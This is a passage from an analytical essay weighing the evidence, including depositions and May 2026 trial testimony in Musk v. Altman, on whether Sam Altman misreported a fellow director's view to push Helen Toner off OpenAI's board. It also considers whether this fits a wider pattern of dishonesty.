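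Zvi argues that the investigation was probably not a real one. His main evidence is a Washington Post report in which someone WilmerHale interviewed said the firm offered no way to share information confidentially. Zvi reasons that if people accuse Altman of retaliating against critics, an investigator who wanted to find wrongdoing would protect those who came forward. Altman had been back in charge since November, so employees had some reason to be cautious.

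The objection has force for the review as a whole, but it matters less for the disputed statement, because the essential witnesses were a few directors. Toner and McCauley had already left the board, and by their own account they spoke bluntly to the investigators. Sutskever still worked at OpenAI, so his position was more delicate. The report about confidentiality also comes from one unnamed person. Lawyers whom a company hires to investigate itself usually answer to the company, so even diligent ones may be unable to promise witnesses much secrecy.

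### Taylor and Summers's reply in The Economist

In May 2024 Toner and McCauley wrote about AI regulation and the events at OpenAI in The Economist. Taylor and Summers responded there that they did "not accept the claims made by Ms Toner and Ms McCauley". They wrote that they had carefully considered both women's "ample input" to the review in reaching their judgments. They said they regretted that Toner kept returning to issues the review had already examined thoroughly.

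Much of their reply concerned safety. They wrote that the review had rejected the idea that any AI safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman, which is consistent with the published summary. However, Toner had said in December 2023 that the dismissal was about trust, not safety, so this did not contradict the reason she had given. They did answer one of her examples, the launch of ChatGPT, by pointing out that OpenAI had released it as a research project built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. They do not seem to have given a comparable answer about what Altman told the directors while he was trying to remove her.

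They also wrote that in six months of nearly daily contact with the company, they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" and consistently collegial with his management team. Both men supervised him closely, so their account counts against the idea that no board could work with him. It is less informative about October 2023, because neither man was a director then, and for about half of the six months Altman knew that outside lawyers were examining his dealings with the previous board.

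## Whether the statement was made, and whether it was deliberately false

The allegation concerns two conversations, and only Altman could have taken part in both. In the first, McCauley may have told him something about Toner. In the second, he described McCauley's views to another director. McCauley and that director each have firsthand knowledge of only one conversation, and everyone else, including Toner, learned of both from someone's description.

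The listener would therefore be the best source on whether Altman made the disputed statement, and McCauley would be the best source on whether it was untrue. Whether Altman knew it was untrue is harder to establish, because that depends on what he believed when he spoke.

### The published versions

Charles Duhigg's New Yorker article of December 2023 gives the vaguest account. Duhigg did not name the directors whose views Altman had allegedly misreported or the directors who had heard him do so, and he did not quote any of the alleged statements. He wrote that "some" directors, in the plural, felt Altman had misrepresented them. His source, a person familiar with the board's discussions, accused Altman of "lying about what other people thought". This person could have been a director, or a lawyer or adviser to whom a director had spoken. Someone familiar with Altman's perspective conceded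 that he had been clumsy but denied manipulation.

On 9 December The New York Times named McCauley. People with knowledge of the conversations told the newspaper that Altman had said to unnamed directors that she wanted Toner off the board. The only words it quoted from the exchange were McCauley's "absolutely false", which it got from other people. OpenAI's one specific reply, also from 2023, was that Altman remembered the conversations differently. That is not a denial that he mentioned McCauley, since two people can remember a conversation differently and still agree about most of it.

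Bloomberg's sources that year gave a broader account, in which Altman suggested to directors that the others agreed Toner should resign. All these versions could describe one conversation that some sources knew in more detail than others, or several conversations in which Altman misreported different people's views. A misunderstanding could easily explain one wrong report about McCauley, but it would be much harder to explain wrong reports about two or three directors in the same few weeks that way.

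Hagey's version, from March 2025, describes a single exchange in which Altman told Sutskever that McCauley had said Toner should leave because of her paper. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, published the same year, also covers the dismissal, but it is separate evidence of this exchange only if Hao heard the story from different people.

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz re-examined the dismissal in an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, which runs to 18,000 words according to Zvi's *OpenAI #16*. They interviewed more than a hundred people and read Sutskever's memos about Altman and Brockman, but their article does not recount the disputed statement. The omission is modest evidence that the memo about Altman does not contain Sutskever's own note of what Altman had told him about McCauley, because they would probably have printed such a note. However, they may have left the story out because it was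 already well known.

If Sutskever's memo does not mention the remark, the reason may be innocent. He testified that the independent directors had asked him for screenshots, and that most or all of those he used came from Murati. There would be no screenshot of a spoken remark. McCauley was also one of the three people he was writing for, and she did not need him to tell her that she had been misquoted.

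### Which director heard it

Some early readers of the New York Times report guessed that the listener was D'Angelo, though the newspaper did not say so. The guess makes sense in terms of board votes, because Sutskever looked like an ally of Altman's at the time, and a report of McCauley's opinion would have been most useful for persuading D'Angelo.

The evidence for Sutskever is better. Hagey names him, and so did testimony that jurors heard in May 2026.

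D'Angelo may have heard the statement too. The New York Times wrote of directors in the plural, and the only directors besides Altman, McCauley and Toner were Brockman, Sutskever and D'Angelo. If the plural is accurate, Altman told at least two of them. A second listener's account would be valuable because two people are unlikely to mishear the same remark in the same way. D'Angelo does not appear to have said publicly whether Altman spoke to him about McCauley's view.

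### What witnesses have said under oath

One sworn answer about this incident is public. Alex Heath, a technology journalist, read through the evidence from Musk v. Altman that became available in January 2026. He reports in *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) that it included partial depositions that Altman, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley gave in 2025. He does not list D'Angelo among the witnesses.

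*‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026), the syndicated version of the article, reproduces part of McCauley's deposition. A lawyer asked her whether each of six incidents was among those that led to Altman's dismissal. One was his "misrepresentation about you allegedly saying Ms. Toner should obviously leave the board", and McCauley answered yes.

The answer carries some weight because, apart from Altman, nobody knows better than McCauley what she said to him. She also did not accept the lawyer's wording of every question. When asked about Altman's "foot-dragging" over adding a safety expert to the board, she replied in her own words that the failure to add one had exacerbated the directors' concerns. She did not reword the question about Toner, though she could have.

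Still, McCauley's answer was a single word in reply to a leading question about why the board had dismissed Altman. The question presupposed the misrepresentation, and she accepted that premise. In the published passage, she does not describe what she told Altman about Toner, whether they discussed the paper, or how she learned what he had said. When the lawyer turned to something Altman had allegedly misreported about OpenAI's legal department, she added that the directors had seen screenshots, but she did not mention any for the disputed statement.

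The word "obviously" was also the lawyer's. It does not appear in thezvi's summary of Hagey's version, and the lawyer could have taken it from a document, an earlier answer or a published account. The summary mentions five of the six incidents on the lawyer's list, omitting only the delay in adding a safety expert. Musk's lawyers had also made Hagey's article an exhibit at Sutskever's deposition, so the question about Toner may have come from the article. If it did, only McCauley's agreement, not the wording of the question, adds evidence to Hagey's account.

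Jurors heard another sworn account in May 2026. Field and Lopatto (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, summarised testimony that Altman had told Sutskever that another director had suggested Toner resign, and that this director said she never had. AIChief's *We are going through the removal of Sam Altman from OpenAI* dates the entry to 6 May. The entry names neither the witness nor the director. The witness was almost certainly Toner, speaking in a video of her deposition, since Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported her describing how the dismissal came about in an earlier instalment of the same live coverage, and the court later returned to her video. The director can hardly be anyone but McCauley, the only other woman on the board.

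Reporters typed their summaries while the video of Toner's testimony played, so the summaries are rough. Adi Robertson understood Toner to say that a "pattern of behavior", rather than any one action, had led to the dismissal. Elizabeth Lopatto, apparently summarising the same testimony, wrote that the primary reason was Altman's lack of candour about his interest in an OpenAI investment fund. The live coverage is therefore good evidence that Toner gave the outline of the episode under oath, but poor evidence of the words she attributed to Altman.

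Toner's evidence is also secondhand, although, as Fortune (2026) reported, she testified that Sutskever had confided some of his concerns.

Testimony about honesty in general cannot fill these gaps, because it is not evidence of what Altman told Sutskever about McCauley. Field and Lopatto reported that McCauley, in her video testimony at trial, described "a culture of lying and a culture of deceit" at OpenAI, which is a judgment about many events. When Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he was completely trustworthy, he replied "I believe so", according to Bloomberg Government.

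Sutskever would be the most useful witness, but his published testimony contains little on this question. When Sarah Eddy, OpenAI's lawyer, asked about his discussion with Altman about Toner's departure, he did not remember the specifics or mention McCauley. One might expect him to remember a statement he later recognised as a lie, but he was testifying two years afterwards, and Eddy had no reason to press him on a subject that could only hurt her client. He also had a poor memory for conversations in general. For example, he could not say for certain whether D'Angelo alone or all three independent directors had asked him to collect the screenshots.

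*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* also has large gaps, as it contains only 27 of the deposition's more than 350 pages. One gap begins as Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, directs Sutskever to a sentence in Hagey's article. That sentence may not be about McCauley, but Sutskever may already have answered the central question on a page that is not public.

The public pages allow a small test of Hagey's accuracy. Eddy read Sutskever two statements Hagey had made about him. Sutskever confirmed that he had been waiting for a board that might replace Altman, but corrected the claim that he had expected OpenAI's employees to cheer the dismissal, saying he had not expected them to feel strongly either way. Hagey's sources seem to have understood Sutskever's thinking fairly well, with some embellishment. Nobody in these pages reads him Hagey's account of what Altman said about McCauley.

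The table sets the versions side by side.

| Version | Whose view Altman allegedly misreported | Who heard him | What he allegedly reported | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The New Yorker, December 2023 | "Some" directors, unnamed | Other directors, unnamed | That they supported removing Toner | A person familiar with the board's discussions |
| The New York Times, December 2023 | McCauley | Unnamed directors | That she wanted Toner off the board | People with knowledge of the conversations |
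| Hagey, March 2025 | McCauley | Sutskever | That she had said Toner should leave because of the paper | Interviews with insiders, but not with Sutskever |
| McCauley's deposition, 2025 | McCauley | Not named in the passage | That she had said Toner should "obviously" leave | A lawyer's wording, which McCauley accepted under oath |
| Trial testimony, May 2026, probably Toner's | A female director, so McCauley | Sutskever | That she had suggested Toner resign | Reporters' summary of a sworn video |

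### Whether the versions are independent

The versions agree on the essential claim that Altman said at least one colleague wanted Toner to go when that colleague had expressed no such wish. How much this agreement proves depends on where each reporter got the story. Apart from Altman's side, the few people who could have supplied it were Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo, Sutskever and anyone those four had confided in.

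Duhigg's source may have been one of the people who spoke to The New York Times. Sutskever swore that he did not talk to Hagey and did not know who had. thezvi presumes that Murati talked to Hagey, but she was not a director, so she would have been repeating what a director had told her about this incident. Most of the reporting probably goes back to one disclosure in the autumn of 2023, when Sutskever told one or more of the independent directors what Altman had said. If so, the five versions show that the directors told a consistent story, but they are not five independent confirmations that it was true.

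Some of the evidence is independent. McCauley can speak for herself about what she did or did not say. Sutskever, who had sided with Altman again by the time the first reports appeared and still held a financial stake in OpenAI, swore that he and Altman had discussed Toner's departure. Altman admits that he wanted Toner removed. But no firsthand witness has said publicly that Altman brought up McCauley when he spoke to Sutskever, which would link these facts.

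There is indirect evidence that Altman made the statement. The directors reportedly asked McCauley whether she wanted Toner off the board. They would have had little reason to ask unless someone had told them that she did, and Altman was the one canvassing the directors. The story was also in print within weeks of his dismissal, before Musk sued in February 2024, so nobody invented it for Musk's case.

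The former directors had another motive for telling the story. By December 2023 they were under heavy criticism for dismissing Altman without a proper explanation, and a clear example of his dishonesty would have helped them. But if they made the story up, McCauley and Toner later supported it under oath in a lawsuit to which neither was a party, knowing that Sutskever and D'Angelo could contradict them. A much simpler explanation is that Altman said something to Sutskever about McCauley's view, and the directors took it as a claim that she wanted Toner to leave.

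Sutskever testified that secondhand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation" when he was asked about a different incident in his memo, for which he had relied on Murati. The directors checked the disputed statement with McCauley, but apparently not with Altman.

### Four explanations

If Altman did report McCauley's view, and McCauley is right that she never expressed it, he could have invented her opinion, exaggerated something she did say, or honestly misread her. Altman could also have said something accurate that Sutskever misheard or misreported.

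If Altman deliberately invented the opinion he attributed to McCauley, she said nothing to him that resembled it. That would explain why her reported denial, "absolutely false," leaves little room for a qualified version, and why Altman has so far not publicly described any remark of hers that he might have been passing on. Someone prepared to invent one colleague's opinion might also have invented others, which would fit the versions from Duhigg and Bloomberg.

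However, Altman probably did talk to McCauley about Toner. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2023 that he had tried to convince each of the other directors, which would include McCauley, so he likely had some response from her to base his statement on. An outright invention would also have been easy to expose, although Altman may not have expected Sutskever and McCauley to discuss it with each other.

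Altman may have exaggerated McCauley's view. If she criticised the paper without wanting Toner to go, her denial and OpenAI's reply about differing memories could both be truthful. McCauley plausibly did have some criticism. Duhigg reported that Toner apologised to the board for not anticipating how people might perceive the paper, which suggests that Toner felt she had to reassure other directors besides Altman.

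But nobody has reported a critical remark by McCauley. If she made one, Altman and OpenAI have had good reason for three years to mention it. Exaggeration can also range from a careless "she agrees with me" to a deliberate change in what she had said, so even firm evidence that Altman exaggerated would not settle whether he meant to deceive Sutskever.

**Honest misreading.** If Altman had sincerely believed that McCauley wanted Toner gone, he would probably have acted on it. His own vote and those of McCauley, Brockman and Sutskever would have made the four he needed, yet there is no sign that he called for a vote or circulated a written consent.

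This counts only somewhat against a sincere belief. Altman may have preferred that Toner resign, and he may have understood that a director can think a colleague should leave and still refuse to vote her out. Sutskever's support may have come later or not lasted, and OpenAI may have changed the bylaws by then. Altman's sworn reference to "misunderstandings" is consistent with a misreading, though he was not speaking about McCauley in particular.

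Nobody has shown publicly that Altman himself used the word "obviously". If he did, a misreading is less likely, because people rarely mistake a lukewarm remark for an emphatic one.

Altman might have told Sutskever that McCauley was unhappy too, or that he expected her to agree, and Sutskever might have remembered this as something she had said. Versions of the allegation differ on whether Altman said that McCauley wanted Toner off the board, had said Toner should leave, or had suggested that she resign. The directors may also have asked McCauley about a stronger claim than the one Altman made, in which case she was denying something he had not said.

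Sutskever was also not a neutral listener, since he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year. He seems to have used the word "lying" broadly. When Eddy asked him what the lie was in one episode in his memo, he answered that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, a fellow researcher, "conflicting things about the way the company would be run". Altman could have done that because he was lying or because he had not made up his mind.

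However, one listener's mistake cannot explain the reports that Altman misrepresented several directors. It also fits poorly with OpenAI's response in 2023. If Altman had never attributed the opinion to McCauley, the natural reply would have been to deny that he had, but the company said only that his recollection was different.

The explanation that Sutskever distorted what Altman told him therefore has the least support. In the other three, Altman did misreport McCauley's view, and the public evidence gives little basis for choosing among them. An innocent mistake is less likely if he misrepresented several directors, but the claim that he did so comes from anonymous sources. It is also less likely because he has not offered an innocent explanation, though he has had legal reasons to say little. It seems reasonable to think that Altman probably told Sutskever something wrong about McCauley's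 view. The evidence is not good enough for anyone else to state as fact that he knew it was wrong.

### What would settle it

Messages from October 2023 would be the best evidence, because they were written before the dispute over Altman's dismissal began. Readers could compare any message from McCauley to Altman about the paper with what he allegedly told Sutskever. A message from Altman to Brockman might be even more useful. Brockman presumably needed no persuading, so if Altman also told him that McCauley wanted Toner off the board, Altman probably believed it. If he told Brockman that she was undecided but told Sutskever that she had made up her mind, that would be strong evidence of a deliberate falsehood.

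Such messages may exist. Fortune reported that lawyers in Musk v. Altman obtained private texts from the days after the dismissal, including one in which Murati told Altman "this is very bad". None of the texts quoted in the press concerns McCauley's view of Toner. If Altman did all his canvassing by phone or in person, the only written record may be what people sent each other afterwards.

Otherwise, Sutskever and Altman would have to answer direct questions under oath. Sutskever could say whether Altman mentioned McCauley and in what words, and Altman could say what he told Sutskever and what McCauley had told him. The unpublished pages of their depositions may already contain some of these answers. D'Angelo could say whether he heard the same report, and McCauley could describe what she did tell Altman about the paper, which her one-word answer left out.

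WilmerHale's interview notes might contain much of the same information, recorded when memories were fresher. People involved in the review told Farrow and Marantz that the firm never wrote a report and gave its findings to Taylor and Summers orally, but lawyers who conduct dozens of interviews usually keep notes. Such notes are normally privileged, so OpenAI would probably have to agree to release them. The notes from Sutskever's interview would be the most useful, because he spoke to the firm within months of his conversation with Altman, well before he testified that he no longer remembered the specifics.

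## Whether the incident shows a pattern of dishonesty

Toner and McCauley both testified that Altman misled people repeatedly, and that this was why they stopped trusting him. If they are right, it is harder to accept an innocent explanation of what he told Sutskever about McCauley, because each of the other occasions would need one too. But this argument holds only if the other occasions happened, were similar and are supported by evidence of their own. Much of what is publicly known about them comes from Sutskever and Murati, who had long discussed Altman's removal with each other.

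### Which doubts came first

The earliest known episode that resembles the disputed statement occurred about a year earlier and concerned the deployment safety board, the joint OpenAI and Microsoft body that reviewed new models before release. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from Hagey's book, Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also failed to tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval.

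OpenAI released ChatGPT at about the same time. Zilis, then a director, testified on 6 May 2026 that the entire board had raised concerns about the lack of communication, according to a Business Insider report quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*. Zilis works for Musk and is the mother of four of his children, so she is not a neutral witness, but her account fits Toner's. Toner testified that she first heard of the release when an OpenAI employee asked another director whether the board knew about it. On the podcast she had said that the directors learned of it from Twitter. Both accounts can be true if directors found out in different ways. In either version, the complaint is that Altman didn't tell the board something, which is a different fault from telling one director something false about another.

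Sutskever confirmed in court on 11 May 2026 that he had been thinking about Altman's removal for a year or more before the vote, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). In Hagey's account, as thezvi summarises it, Sutskever turned against Altman after learning that Altman had promised both him and Jakub Pachocki that they could direct the company's research, causing confusion that wasted months of work.

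According to the same summary, Murati also complained that Brockman, who reported to her, went over her head to Altman whenever he and Murati disagreed. When she raised her concerns with Altman, he brought the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings until she said she would not share her feedback with the board.

These complaints reached the independent directors in the autumn of 2023. Toner testified that a starting point for the decision to dismiss Altman came when Sutskever got in touch to confide his concerns, as Ortutay and O'Brien report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026). Based on the dates Toner has given, Sutskever probably called her first, then Murati described her experience of Altman, and then Altman made the disputed statement to Sutskever, who was already working against him. Nobody has published exact dates, and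 the conversations may have overlapped.

For Toner and Sutskever, at least, the incident confirmed a suspicion they already held. Less is known about when D'Angelo and McCauley began to doubt Altman. McCauley may have found this episode more convincing than the earlier ones because she knew firsthand that the report was wrong.

The directors' prior suspicion of Altman probably helped them discover the discrepancy, and it also made them more likely to treat it as a lie. Two colleagues who trusted him might have learned the same facts, assumed he had misunderstood McCauley, and told him so.

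### The Sutskever memo

Those autumn conversations led to the Sutskever memo. Sutskever testified in his deposition that he had already discussed its subject with the independent directors when D'Angelo, or perhaps all three of them, asked whether he had screenshots. He did not remember when this was, so it is unclear whether he wrote the memo before or after the directors discovered the discrepancy about McCauley.

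He responded with a 52-page memo, which he sent to the three independent directors in a disappearing email because he was worried about leaks. On the first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of pitting them against one another. He had told the directors this before they asked for the memo, and he testified that he thought the appropriate action was "termination". He also sent them a similar memo criticising Brockman.

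The directors had asked Sutskever, who already considered Altman dishonest, for material to support that view, rather than commissioning an open inquiry into Altman's honesty. This was a reasonable way to find out whether Sutskever had evidence for his accusations, but material chosen to support them is a poor guide to how often Altman's statements were true.

In his deposition, Sutskever said he had considered Altman's removal for about a year and collected screenshots after the directors' request. Reuters reported from the trial that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board, which would make the memo the product of a longer private investigation. The Reuters report also mentions the directors' request, so it may have confused the two periods.

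The memo has a section headed "Pitting People Against Each Other". Its examples include "Daniela versus Mira" and "Dario versus Greg, Ilya". Daniela and Dario Amodei are siblings who left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic, so these episodes were more than two years old when Sutskever wrote about them. Murati was his source for the first. In the second, Dario Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions. Sutskever testified that his overall sense was that they were unfair, and that Altman should have refused them outright.

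This is mainly a complaint about indecision. A chief executive who avoids a decision can leave two people each believing he is on their side, and both will feel deceived when they learn the truth. The Pachocki episode, which Sutskever did call lying, may have been another such case. The disputed statement would have had a similar effect by encouraging Sutskever to side against Toner. It is a more serious charge, though, because Altman can be vague about his own intentions without saying anything false, but whether McCauley had said that Toner should leave is a matter of fact.

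Sarah Eddy, OpenAI's lawyer, spent much of her questioning on how Sutskever knew what he had written. Murati had supplied most or all of the screenshots, including texts between Altman and Brockman and her own review of Altman. She had also passed on to Sutskever a claim from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, about why Altman had left a previous job. Sutskever did not check it with Lightcap. He also did not speak to Jason Kwon, the company lawyer whose advice Altman had allegedly misreported, or to Diane Yoon, who had attended meetings between Altman and Murati.

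In the memo, Sutskever had recommended that its readers talk to Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, and had listed Peter Welinder as a witness. He did not know whether anyone had approached McGrew or Ryder, and to his knowledge no director had spoken to Welinder. Asked why he had not questioned the people he named, he said it had not occurred to him. "I fully believed the information that Mira was giving me," he testified. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this", but had learned no facts that changed his view of the episode Eddy was asking about.

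Eddy was acting for OpenAI and had an incentive to make the memo look poorly supported. Her point about sourcing is still good, but it applies more to the stories than to the screenshots, because a screenshot of something Altman wrote does not depend on Murati's memory, even if she supplied it. However, Murati chose which messages to pass on and Sutskever chose which to use, so the directors would not necessarily have seen an exchange in which Altman corrected himself or reported a colleague's view accurately.

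### Two similar cases

Most of the known complaints about Altman concern either things he did not disclose, such as his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund, or how he treated his executives. These do not closely resemble the disputed statement, but two other complaints are much closer to it.

One allegation involves GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. According to Sutskever, Altman told Murati that OpenAI's lawyers had said the model did not have to go through the deployment safety board (DSB). The memo covers this under the heading "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB".

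Jurors heard Murati's evidence on this in a video deposition on 6 May 2026. A lawyer asked whether Altman was telling the truth when he said this to her, and she answered "No", as Dupré reports in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (2026). According to techyes' *Openai musk v altman mira murati* (2026), she had checked with Kwon, who joined OpenAI as general counsel in 2021. She found that his account differed from Altman's and sent the model through the deployment safety board.

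Murati knows directly what Altman told her, and she learned Kwon's opinion from Kwon. The public knows of Kwon's denial mainly through her testimony and Hagey's reporting. Kwon might have said something to Altman that Altman could have taken as clearance, for example that the rules arguably did not cover a model so similar to one already reviewed. This is conjecture, and Altman has not publicly offered this explanation.

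Accounts also differ on whether the model skipped the review. At the trial, Musk's lawyer asked Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofit governance, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model proved safe, Piedmont Exedra reported. His answer is not evidence that either assumption is true, and the first is hard to reconcile with Murati's account. Sutskever said in his deposition that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the deployment safety board, or whether Altman had wanted it to. thezvi treats the model as having bypassed the review, and thinks the decision "was not crazy" but that lying about the lawyers' opinion was unacceptable. thezvi is right to separate the two questions, because whether Altman misreported Kwon does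 not depend on what later happened to the model.

The other case dates from the winter of 2022, when Altman allegedly told the directors that the deployment safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner found that it had approved only one. thezvi and *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* give the same numbers, but both are summarising Hagey, so they don't independently confirm them.

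This should be the easiest of the three cases to check, because a review body normally leaves some record when it approves a feature. That record would show what the body had approved, but not what Altman believed. He might have expected the other two approvals to follow, or have mistaken informal encouragement from someone on the deployment safety board for a decision.

| | Disputed statement | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 enhancements |
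|---|---|---|---|
| When | October 2023 | By autumn 2023 | Winter 2022 |
| Who heard Altman's claim | Sutskever | Murati | The board |
| Whose position he allegedly misreported | McCauley's | The legal department's | The deployment safety board's |
| What he allegedly claimed | She had said Toner should leave | The model did not need a safety review | Three enhancements had approval |
| How the discrepancy emerged | Other directors asked McCauley | Murati asked Kwon | Toner learned that only one had approval |

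In all three cases, Altman allegedly told someone falsely that an absent party had agreed to or approved something. The claims were also convenient, because listeners who believed them had less reason to resist Toner's removal, insist on a review, or ask further questions about GPT-4.

The three cases are only partly alike. Altman allegedly misreported a private opinion in one, legal advice in another and a formal decision in the third. Misunderstanding an opinion is easier to excuse than miscounting approvals. As chief technology officer, Murati could correct the claim about GPT-4 Turbo by asking Kwon and sending the model for review. Altman's claim about McCauley concerned who would sit on the board that supervised him, and the directors who caught it had no similar routine way to correct it.

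The listeners also had different relationships with Altman. Murati worked for him, and an employee may hesitate to check what her chief executive has told her, whereas checking was part of the directors' job. Toner looked into the approvals, which suggests that at least one director was checking well before the events of October 2023.

### What the witnesses told the jury

In May 2026, a jury heard testimony about Altman's honesty from four of his former colleagues. Sutskever testified in person, and the jury watched recorded depositions of the other three.

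On 6 May Murati testified that she was concerned about Altman saying "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Business Insider quoted the end of that sentence as "a completely different thing to another person". The difference matters a little, because a manager can tell two people different things without contradicting himself. Asked whether she had found Altman candid, truthful and honest by the autumn of 2023, she replied "Not always". She also agreed that he had undermined her and pitted executives against one another.

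Murati called her criticism "completely management related" and did not present it as a matter of safety or, for the most part, of character. According to Business Insider, she said that Altman had trouble "making decisions on big controversial things" and a habit of telling people what they wanted to hear. She had also wanted him to remain chief executive. She now runs a rival AI company and might have some interest in damaging him, but if that were her aim, she would be unlikely to volunteer that she had supported his return.

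Toner's deposition, which the court also played on 6 May, contains the description closest to the disputed statement. According to The Ringer's *Do You Always Tell the Truth?* (2026), she said Altman often steered colleagues toward the result he wanted by "putting words in other people's mouths". She was accusing him of repeatedly misreporting what others thought, which is more specific than a general charge of dishonesty. She attributed the dismissal to "a pattern of behavior", with "no one single cause". Besides Altman's dealings with the board, she cited concerns that two of his senior managers had raised. These were presumably Sutskever and Murati, so that part of her evidence overlaps with theirs.

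McCauley's testimony followed on 7 May. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI CEO's integrity challenged in US trial over charitable breach claims*, reported that jurors heard from two former directors that day, perhaps because the court was still playing part of Toner's video. McCauley had joined the board in November 2018 and had observed Altman longer than Toner had. She spoke of "buckets of concerns", including lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior staff. She also described "repeated crisis events" that stemmed from his behaviour, and said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

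McCauley also described a "toxic culture of lying", as quoted in *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026). Piedmont Exedra reported that the board was hearing about this culture, and that other people at OpenAI were said to be copying Altman's dishonesty. Here McCauley was relaying what employees had told the directors. Her account is more reliable on her own loss of trust, and most reliable on what she herself had said about Toner.

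Sutskever testified on 11 May that he had written the memo and had accused Altman in it of a pattern of lying. He described Altman's conduct as "not conducive to any grand goal". He had signed the letter calling for Altman's return, but said he did so to try to save the company, so signing it was not a retraction of the memo. His stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial, and he stood to lose a great deal if his evidence helped Musk, which makes it unlikely that he exaggerated in court. However, his testimony does not prove the accusation or make the sources he used in 2023 more reliable.

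Altman told the jury the next day that he did not agree with testimony that depicted him as dishonest.

### From separate examples to a pattern

When the trial began, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told jurors that if they disbelieved a witness on one point, they could disregard everything the witness said or reject only the part they thought untrue, The Ringer reported. The directors had faced much the same choice about what Altman told them.

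The disputed statement supports a charge of general dishonesty only if Altman knew it was false, and the public evidence does not establish that. Someone who deliberately deceives a colleague to get his way may do it again, but mishearing a colleague is not evidence of dishonesty.

The directors could also reason from earlier episodes to the remark about McCauley. If Altman had misreported other people's positions before, and always in ways that suited him, they had grounds to doubt that he had simply misunderstood her. This ordinary inference becomes circular if the directors called the earlier episodes lies because of the remark about McCauley, and then called that remark a lie because of the earlier episodes. That may have happened. The GPT-4 approvals do not seem to have led the board to act against Altman in the winter of 2022, and the directors may have come to see them as more sinister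 once they knew about the remark.

We can avoid circular reasoning by starting with what each absent party said or approved. McCauley knows what she told Altman, Kwon knows what he advised, and the deployment safety board either approved the enhancements or did not. None of these facts depends on an opinion of Altman's character. If the allegations are accurate, he misreported other people's positions at least three times in about a year, but this doesn't settle whether he did so deliberately.

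Whether three inaccurate reports suggest a pattern depends on how many reports were made and how many were checked. Suppose a chief executive passes on a colleague's view ten times a week, or about 500 times in a working year. Three errors in 500 would be an excellent record. But if his listeners had checked only four of those reports and found three wrong, they would have good reason to be alarmed. Nobody knows which situation is closer to Altman's, because nobody has counted his accurate reports, and his listeners presumably never checked most of what he told them.

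Sutskever's memo doesn't show how often Altman reported accurately, because Sutskever was collecting examples for a charge he had already made and had no use for accurate reports. According to thezvi, he assembled dozens of examples of alleged lies and other bad behaviour. A long list selected this way can show that a kind of conduct occurred and was not confined to a brief period. It is much weaker evidence that the conduct was "consistent", which is a claim about how often it happened. The two cases that most resemble the disputed statement should also be treated with caution, since anyone who searches dozens of complaints for a resemblance is likely to find one.

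If Altman invented McCauley's opinion to remove a director, that would be unacceptable even if he reported accurately on many other subjects. The objection about selection applies only to the claim of a pattern, not to the individual allegations.

The dependence on Murati is a separate problem. However many episodes Sutskever recorded from her, the directors had only her account of them, and if she misunderstood or resented Altman's way of working, that could have biased every one. Sutskever and Murati each told the directors that Altman could not be trusted, but the second opinion added little because the two had been discussing the matter for a long time and had probably influenced each other.

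This objection weakens the memo as a whole more than it weakens the three cases in the table. Sutskever heard one of Altman's claims, Murati another and the board the third. McCauley could judge the disputed statement without relying on Murati, and Toner's discovery about the approvals does not appear to have come from her. Even in the GPT-4 Turbo case, the evidence is stronger than it was in 2023. The directors read about it in a memo by someone who had not spoken to Kwon about it, whereas the jury heard from Murati, who had taken part in the conversation with Altman and checked the claim with Kwon. She was also under oath and had more to lose from an inaccurate story than when she was confiding in a colleague.

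The three cases therefore give fairly good support to the claim that Altman was unreliable when he described what other people had agreed to. They give less support to the claim that he was lying, because one innocent habit could explain all three. A chief executive who is optimistic, hurried and reluctant to hear objections might regularly mistake a hesitant answer for a yes. He would then report McCauley's irritation as a wish to see Toner go, a lawyer's tentative remark as clearance, and two approvals he expected as already given. The errors would suit him because he heard what he hoped to hear. Murati's description of a man who struggled with difficult decisions and told people what they wanted to hear fits both this habit and deliberate deceit.

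A habit of misreporting colleagues' views is harder to excuse once someone has pointed it out. If Toner told Altman in the winter of 2022 that he had been wrong about the approvals, or Murati told him that Kwon disagreed with him, then by October 2023 he had reason to be careful about speaking for other people. Knowing whether either of them did so would help distinguish carelessness from dishonesty. It would also help to know how Altman reported absent colleagues' views when they were inconvenient for him. If he usually reported them accurately, the mistakes in his favour would need an explanation other than mishearing. If he garbled those too, carelessness would look more likely. The memo probably contains few examples of either kind, because the directors had asked Sutskever for evidence to support his accusations.

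## How much the incident contributed to the dismissal, and whether it justified it

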